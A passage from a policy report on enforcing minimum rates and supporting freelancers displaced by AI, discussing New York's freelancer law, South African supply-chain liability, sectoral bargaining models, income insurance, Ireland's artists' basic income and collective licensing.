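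That minimum covered only hourly jobs. To cover fixed-price contracts, a law could require platforms to record the agreed number of revisions and to ask freelancers how long each job took. Freelancers might exaggerate, and clients might press them to report fewer hours, but inspectors could use large gaps to decide which jobs to investigate.

Governments could make the platform pay any shortfall from the minimum rate if it cannot identify the client. This would work best against a platform that has offices or bank accounts in the country. It would not help if the client and freelancer met on the platform and then arranged the next job by e-mail. A high minimum would give clients a stronger reason to do this, especially if they could also avoid the platform's charges.

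### Written contracts and payment deadlines

New York City's Freelance Isn't Free Act, which took effect in May 2017, gives freelancers the right to a written contract for work worth $800 or more. Clients must pay by the agreed date or, if there is none, within 30 days after the work is finished, and may not retaliate against freelancers who claim their rights (Gothamist, 2017). New York State has had a similar law since August 2024. Neither law sets a minimum rate, so a client can comply while paying very little.

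New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received 2,542 complaints under the city's freelancer law in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Clients answered 74% of the department's notices. According to DCWP, at least 773 freelancers reported that they then received money they were owed, totaling $2.9 million, or about $3,750 each. The true total is probably higher, because many freelancers did not report what happened.

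This is a useful result for a service that DCWP says involves no investigation or enforcement action. But the city has about 1.3 million freelancers, so the department received only about four complaints a year for every 10,000 of them. People who complained in the first year were also better placed to do so than most freelancers. According to the department, then called DCA, 86% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 49% of all freelancers in the city, and 97% reported English as their primary language, compared with 50%.

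The city can go further against clients that repeatedly break the law. It investigated the production company Splashlight after more than two dozen freelancers complained (DCWP), and in June 2025 it settled with the media company BuzzFeed over late payments (DCWP, *Freelance Isn't Free Act*). This approach suits cases against clients that hire many freelancers, since a shop that underpays one illustrator once will rarely show a pattern of violations.

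Written contracts would still make a minimum rate easier to enforce because they record the price and the work the client ordered. The $800 threshold is too high for this purpose because it leaves out many of the small jobs that clients now give to AI.

### Liability along the supply chain

When a client pays an agency too little, the agency may be unable to pay its freelancers the minimum. South Africa's clothing industry has a similar problem. Retailers buy from design houses, which supply the materials and hire factories to sew the clothes. In *South Africa* (2026), an investigation by the local news agency GroundUp, a factory owner says that factories get about 3.50 rand for a T-shirt that sells for 80. If half of the 3.50 goes on labour, a factory has to make about 18 shirts per worker per hour to afford the minimum wage of 32 rand an hour.

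The clothing agreement makes a company that contracts out work jointly liable if its supplier breaks the rules, unless the supplier pays at least 80% of the minimum. Godfrey and colleagues report that design houses encouraged factories to become worker co-operatives, whose members did not legally count as employees. In 2013 Parliament passed a law to close this loophole, but it did not take effect until April 2019. Clients could try to avoid a minimum rate by asking freelancers to set up one-person companies, so the rate would have to cover those too.

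The council is now testing how far up the supply chain it can enforce its rules. In 2026 it asked a court to liquidate the design house Drake Clothing, which it accuses of building its business model on factories that break the rules (GroundUp's *Sweatshop saga*, 2026). It then took action against a second design house, Gemelli. Both companies deny wrongdoing. The council named major retailers in both cases but sought nothing from them (GroundUp's *Sweatshops saga*).

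Joint liability could help freelancers where a large company buys through an agency, such as when a streaming service orders subtitles. The streaming service would then have a reason to pay the agency enough and to check what the agency pays translators. The clothing council's Western Cape office has used the rule without going to court. It asked design houses for lists of their suppliers, inspected those factories and worked with both sides to correct violations. Agencies could be required to provide similar lists of their subcontractors.

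Stronger enforcement can also push work abroad. A former municipal official told GroundUp that after inspections in February 2026, several factories in Newcastle closed and others looked for premises in Eswatini and Lesotho, where wages are lower. A translation agency can move work abroad more easily than a factory because it can send the next text to someone in another country without relocating any machines.

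### Public purchasing

Public bodies can refuse to buy from suppliers that cannot prove they pay the minimum. South African clothing firms need a compliance certificate from the bargaining council to compete for public contracts or get government support for the industry. Enforcement usually depends on a worker complaining, but here the supplier has to provide evidence. A court service could require translation agencies to show what they pay per word before awarding them a contract.

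The certificate matters much less to firms that sell only to private clients. The council's lawyer told GroundUp that 92% of Newcastle's 300 clothing manufacturers did not have one. GroundUp could not verify this, and a factory owner put the number of factories at fewer than 160. But an employee of a major retailer confirmed that retailers bought from non-compliant factories because the compliant ones could not meet demand.

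### Claims by unions

A union or bargaining council can bring a case without asking an individual worker to confront the client. If a South African clothing firm ignores an order to comply, the council can take it to arbitration as its own dispute. But the council's interests may differ from the workers'. A labour department official complained to Godfrey and colleagues that councils had a reason to impose excessive fines because they relied on the money.

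Freelancers' associations could collect evidence from many members and sue the worst clients on their behalf. VdÜ already gathers details of more than a thousand contracts for its surveys. To protect individual members, the law would have to let the association sue without naming them, since a small publisher could otherwise easily identify who had complained. The association would also have to afford the case, which will be difficult in trades with few members and low incomes.

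### Which work each measure reaches

| Measure | Work it could reach | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on platforms | Jobs that clients pay for through the platform, including some from abroad | Jobs arranged directly |
| Written contracts and payment deadlines | Direct work for identifiable local clients | Low fees paid on time; freelancers who are afraid to complain |
| Liability along the supply chain | Subtitling, translation and design bought through agencies | Small clients who hire directly |
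| Public purchasing conditions | Work for public bodies and their suppliers | Purely private work |
| Claims by unions | Publishers, agencies and other clients with many freelancers | One-off clients; trades without a strong association |

These measures would do little to protect a designer whom a foreign café owner finds on social media and pays directly. The designer's government has no power over the café, whose own government has no record of the job. Enforcing minimum rates against private customers who order a single portrait or translation would be almost as hard, even in the same country. If a client uses a chatbot instead of hiring a freelancer, there is no fee to check.

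## What designs are proposed, and what else could help displaced freelancers?

Recent American proposals for bargaining over AI mostly concern employees. The one that comes closest to covering freelancers could still leave out those who work most independently. Even a well-designed bargaining scheme would do little for people who have lost all their commissions. They would need insurance, retraining or direct payments, and much of the money would have to come from taxes, because a single freelance trade can raise only small sums.

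### Four American proposals

In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026), Patrick Oakford wants Congress to lift the federal restriction that stops states from arranging multi-employer bargaining over AI. The change would matter most to private-sector employees and make little difference to genuine freelancers, because states can already give them bargaining rights.

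*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders for the Economic Policy Institute in the same month, recommends the PRO Act, a federal bill that would make it easier to form a union. The bill would also change how the law classifies contractors, but it doesn't include sectoral bargaining, according to *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* from Equitable Growth, another Washington think tank. The bill could therefore help people whose clients have wrongly labelled them self-employed, but it wouldn't give an illustrator with thirty clients anyone to negotiate with.

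Aurelia Glass argues in the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) that unions help workers keep their jobs or find new ones when technology changes, but that high membership is sometimes not enough. The think tank has estimated that sectoral bargaining could raise the number of Americans under collective agreements from 16.5 million to 42.4 million. Glass's summary refers to workers in general. Freelancers would benefit only if the law establishing the bargaining included people without an employer.

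The most detailed proposal is the *State Sectoral Bargaining Act*, a model state law that Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy published in July 2026. A seven-member state board would define sectors, certify negotiators and approve agreements, which would bind every employer in the sector. It would cover anyone whose work is "not completely free from the control or direction" of a client, whatever their contract calls them. An illustrator who follows a detailed brief and redraws a picture at the publisher's request might qualify, but one who chooses her own subject and style might not.

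The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide & FAQs* says that states could already apply the model to genuine independent contractors, or limit it to bargaining over AI. A state would have to widen the definition of a covered worker to be sure of including independent illustrators.

The model law also requires negotiators to discuss jobs that AI eliminates or changes. The board gives both sides free access to independent technologists who can check what the software does, which helps when clients bluff about AI.

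### Applying the model to commissioned illustration

Suppose a government adapts the Harvard model for 3,000 illustrators. Their clients spend €30 million a year on commissions, of which €12 million comes from publishers, €9 million from advertising agencies and €9 million from thousands of small businesses.

The model lets a union define a sector by industry, occupation, type of product or another clear common interest. The board presumes that a definition is reasonable if it uses standard industry codes, but these would put a publisher and a brewery in different sectors even if both buy the same kind of picture. A sector for the whole occupation would include both, but somebody would have to tell the brewery, which orders one label a year, that a minimum rate exists, and then check that it pays. A sector limited to pictures commissioned by publishers and advertising agencies would be more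 manageable and would cover 70% of the spending, but it would leave out illustrators who work only for small businesses.

Somebody also has to negotiate for the clients. In the more interventionist of the model's two versions, the board can appoint a negotiator if no employer or association volunteers, so publishers could not avoid talks by claiming to have no mandate, as Germany's book publishers did with literary translators. The model gives each employer votes in proportion to the number of workers it employs in the sector, which makes little sense if the same illustrator works for nine publishers in a year. If votes depended on spending on commissions instead, publishers would have 57% of the clients' votes and agencies 43%, and a company that had already replaced its illustrators with AI would have hardly any say over what its rivals must pay.

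To get workers' contact details, a union needs the support of 5% of the sector or 200 people, whichever is fewer. To negotiate, it needs 25% or 1,000 people. If 2,400 of the illustrators work for publishers or agencies, the thresholds are 120 and 600. All workers in the sector then vote on the agreement. Under the model, laid-off workers can vote if they have a right to be recalled, but an illustrator whose last client has switched to AI has no such right. A freelance version could give a vote to anyone who sold a commission in the past three years. Otherwise, only people who still have work would decide whether to ask for higher fees or a fund for those without any.

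A price per picture would be easier to check than an hourly rate. One price for every picture would be too crude, however, so negotiators might set €150 for a small drawing inside a book and €900 for a cover, including two rounds of changes. They would need to alter two of the model's rules:

- The model judges pay and conditions as a package, so a publisher could pay less than the minimum and argue that faster payment makes up for it. For freelancers, the fee itself should be binding.
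- The model forbids negotiators from setting prices in product markets. The law would have to state that the fee for a commissioned picture counts as pay for labour.

Under the model, agreements last three to five years, and their terms normally stay in force after they expire. That is far too long to fix fees that depend on what AI can do. Rules on payment deadlines and changes could last three years, and negotiators could review the fees every six months.

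At each review, negotiators would have to work out how much of any fall in commissions was due to a high rate and how much to better software. To separate the two, they could raise the rate for covers first and leave the rate for inside pictures unchanged. If orders for covers then fell by 20% and orders for inside pictures by 15%, the higher rate would probably explain about five percentage points of the fall in covers. The comparison would mislead them if AI had improved more at one kind of picture than the other.

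The remaining choice is who pays to run the scheme. Under the model, businesses with employees pay an annual fee, which the Center for Labor and a Just Economy compares to the tax of up to $42 per employee that American employers pay to help administer unemployment insurance. At that rate, a publisher with ten employees would pay $420 a year, however many pictures it commissioned. A 1% charge on commissions would be fairer to companies that never buy illustrations. It would raise €210,000 a year from the publishers and agencies in the example, but if they halved their spending because of AI, it would raise only €105,000, leaving the board with less money when it needed to review the rates more often.

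### Insurance against lost commissions

A minimum of €150 a picture does not help an illustrator who sells no pictures, so critics can reasonably object that bargaining is the wrong tool for her. Brookings (2026), an American research institute, divides responses to AI into "brakes" on automation, "steers" that influence employers and workers, "buffers" such as a stronger safety net, and broader "shifts". Minimum rates and rules on AI use are mainly brakes and steers, but an illustrator without commissions needs a buffer.

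Unemployment insurance is the obvious way to support displaced freelancers, but in the United States it normally excludes the self-employed. Equitable Growth notes that Congress temporarily made unemployed freelancers and gig workers eligible during the 2020 pandemic. The National Employment Law Project (NELP) argues that Congress should have reformed the existing system then instead of adding a patchwork of new programmes. A separate insurance fund for illustrators could repeat this mistake. But ordinary unemployment insurance is designed for people who lose a job, and a freelancer usually loses orders gradually, with no employer to confirm a dismissal.

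Insurance for freelancers could cover a fall in income instead. One possible formula is

benefit = *r* × max[0, (1 − *d*)*Ȳ* − *Y*],

where *Ȳ* is the person's average monthly income over, say, the previous two years, *Y* is current monthly income, *d* is the share of the loss-free income that the insurance ignores, and *r* is the share of the remaining loss that it pays. Take an illustrator who used to earn €3,000 a month and now earns €1,500. If *d* is 20% and *r* is 60%, she receives 0.6 × (2,400 − 1,500) = €540. With no commissions at all, she would receive €1,440.

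If a tenth of the members suffer the first kind of loss at any time, the fund needs €54 a month from each member. If AI halves the income of half the members, the fund needs €270 a month from each, or 12% of their new average income of €2,250. Private or sector-wide insurance works well when a few people have a bad year for different reasons, but not when a new image generator hits everyone in the trade at once. The government would have to spread that risk across the economy.

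Freelancers who expect to lose work also have the strongest reason to join, which would make voluntary insurance expensive. Compulsory membership would avoid this. The fund would still have to check that members had not delayed their invoices or turned down work, and it would have to stop paying eventually. If the two-year average keeps moving, the illustrator's low income will gradually bring it down, and her payments will shrink until they end. That is reasonable for a temporary fall in orders, but it leaves her without support if her trade never recovers.

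### Retraining

Equitable Growth suggests that sectoral agreements could guarantee continued pay and retraining for workers whose jobs firms automate. An employer can keep paying an employee who is retraining, but when an illustrator loses a little work from each of nine publishers, no single publisher has an obvious duty to pay. All nine could instead contribute to a common fund that pays the illustrator during retraining.

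Publishers have some reason to pay for short courses for illustrators they still hire, for example in art direction or preparing pictures for animation. They have little reason to help an illustrator become a nurse. Retraining for another career would therefore mostly need public money, and illustrators would need an income during the course. The current American unemployment system would not provide this. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that the system was not designed as a retraining programme or as a response to long disruptions.

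It is also hard to know what to train for. An illustrator who takes a six-month course in web development would compete for scarce entry-level jobs in a field where clients also use AI. A course is more likely to lead to work if an employer has agreed to hire people who complete it, but few freelance clients could make that promise.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland tested a more direct form of help, a basic income for artists, in a pilot that ran from August 2022 to February 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*). The government randomly chose 2,000 artists and cultural workers from about 8,000 eligible applicants and paid each of them €325 a week, or €16,900 a year. About 1,000 other people formed a control group. Because a lottery decided who received the money, later differences between the two groups are good evidence of its effects.

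Recipients of Ireland's pilot basic income for the arts spent more time on their art, worked fewer hours in other sectors, and reported less depression and anxiety, according to the Government of Ireland's *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme*. The government's *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Research Scheme 2022* adds that they typically produced more work and experienced less deprivation, and that the payment helped keep people in the arts.

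An illustrator who receives €325 a week can afford to refuse a bad offer, which could make it harder for clients to push down her fee. But if the payment keeps more illustrators in a shrinking market and lets them produce more work, they may undercut each other to win the remaining commissions. A minimum rate would limit this undercutting.

The pilot cost €105 million, or just under €72 million after extra tax revenue and savings on welfare, and an official cost-benefit analysis found that society gained €1.39 for each euro of public money, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. Almost €80 million of the benefit was the estimated value of better psychological wellbeing, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports. Without it, the benefits come to about 30 cents per euro. Less anxiety is a real benefit that displaced freelancers would share,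 but the result depends heavily on how economists value it.

The government has since made the scheme permanent, although each group of 2,000 recipients gets the money for only three years. More than 10,000 people applied in 2026. By early December officials had selected 1,247, and the remaining places were to be filled after the last appeals. Some rejected applicants called the process "maddening" and complained that it lacked transparency (The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026)). Baker, who supports a universal basic income, reports complaints that the new conditions are stricter than the pilot's.

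The scheme was not designed for displaced workers, and because it selects people by lottery, a successful illustrator can win a place while a colleague who has lost every client gets nothing. King's College London reports that some people who won places in the pilot were reluctant to say so, for fear of upsetting the thousands who had not. Ireland's budget for 2027 includes €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). Paying 10,000 people would cost about €169 million a year. Eligibility could depend on a large fall in income instead of a lottery, but officials would then have to verify the loss, and artists who had never earned much would be excluded.

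### Payments from AI developers

AI developers train image generators on pictures that illustrators have already made. If developers had to pay for this use, an illustrator could receive money even after her commissions stopped. Negotiating with every illustrator separately would be impractical, so a collecting society could offer one licence covering all its members' work and distribute the payments among them.

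Nordic countries have used a broader version, the extended collective licence, since the 1960s, originally so that broadcasters did not have to trace every composer and author. A society that represents a substantial number of authors in a field signs an agreement with a user, and the law extends the licence to similar works by authors who never joined. Non-members are entitled to payment and can usually withdraw their works. EU law now allows member states to create such licences if they include safeguards for non-members.

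An extended licence resembles an extended collective agreement, because in both cases a representative organisation negotiates terms that also apply to outsiders. But extending a collective agreement mainly binds clients who did not sign, whereas extending a licence mainly binds authors who did not join the collecting society. An AI developer that refuses to sign an extended licence owes nothing under it. It has a reason to sign only if training without permission could lead to expensive lawsuits or the loss of valuable data. If copyright law permits the training anyway, the developer has little reason to buy a licence.

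The payments would also be a poor match for the income illustrators lose. Suppose developers pay the 3,000 illustrators in the example €3 million a year, while clients cut their spending on commissions from €30 million to €15 million. On average, each illustrator loses €5,000 and receives €1,000. If the society pays according to the number of pictures in the training data, most of the money goes to people with large portfolios, including some who still have plenty of work. A beginner who cannot find a first commission gets almost nothing. The society could reserve a share for people whose income has fallen, but members with large portfolios would have to agree to give up part of their payment.

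### What a sector agreement could fund

| Tool | What it offers someone with no commissions | Who could pay | Role for a sector agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income insurance | Part of the lost income for a limited time | Freelancers and clients; taxpayers if the whole trade loses work | Could cover ordinary ups and downs |
| Retraining | A route into other work | Clients for short courses; taxpayers for a new career | Could run courses within the trade |
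| Direct income support | A regular payment that does not depend on orders | Taxpayers | Little, because of the cost |
| Collective licence | Payment for pictures already made | AI developers | Could add a share of licence income to a hardship fund |

Germany already charges clients to help finance social insurance for self-employed artists and writers. The insured pay half of the contributions, clients pay about 30% through a levy on freelance fees, and the federal government pays about 20%. The system covers health care, long-term care and pensions, but not lost commissions. Its levy also has the same weakness as a charge on commissions in the illustration example, because a publisher that generates a picture itself pays no artist and so owes no levy on it.

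A levy on AI output would raise more money as clients replaced more people with AI. If publishers and agencies paid €20 for each AI-generated picture and published 50,000 a year, they would contribute €1 million a year. The levy would also make each AI picture €20 more expensive, so the most a client would pay an illustrator for the same picture would rise by €20. But the fund's administrators would need to know which pictures came from AI, and clients would have a reason to hide it. The rules should also exempt pictures by illustrators who use AI themselves and receive the minimum fee, so that the levy doesn't tax some of the people it is meant to help.

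A small charge on sales would be much easier to collect. If the same companies sell books and advertising worth €1 billion, a 0.1% charge raises €1 million, however they make the pictures. It would not discourage them from using AI, and competitors outside the sector would not have to pay it. Clients might accept it more readily than a high minimum rate because the cost is predictable and they could still choose the cheapest way to get a picture.

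Either source would raise little compared with what freelancers lose. If AI halves the €21 million that publishers and agencies spend on illustrations, illustrators lose €10.5 million a year, and a €1 million fund could replace less than a tenth of that. If the fund helped only the worst cases, it could give 200 people €5,000 each, which would cover some rent during a short course or a search for new clients. Supporting them for several years would require money from general taxation.
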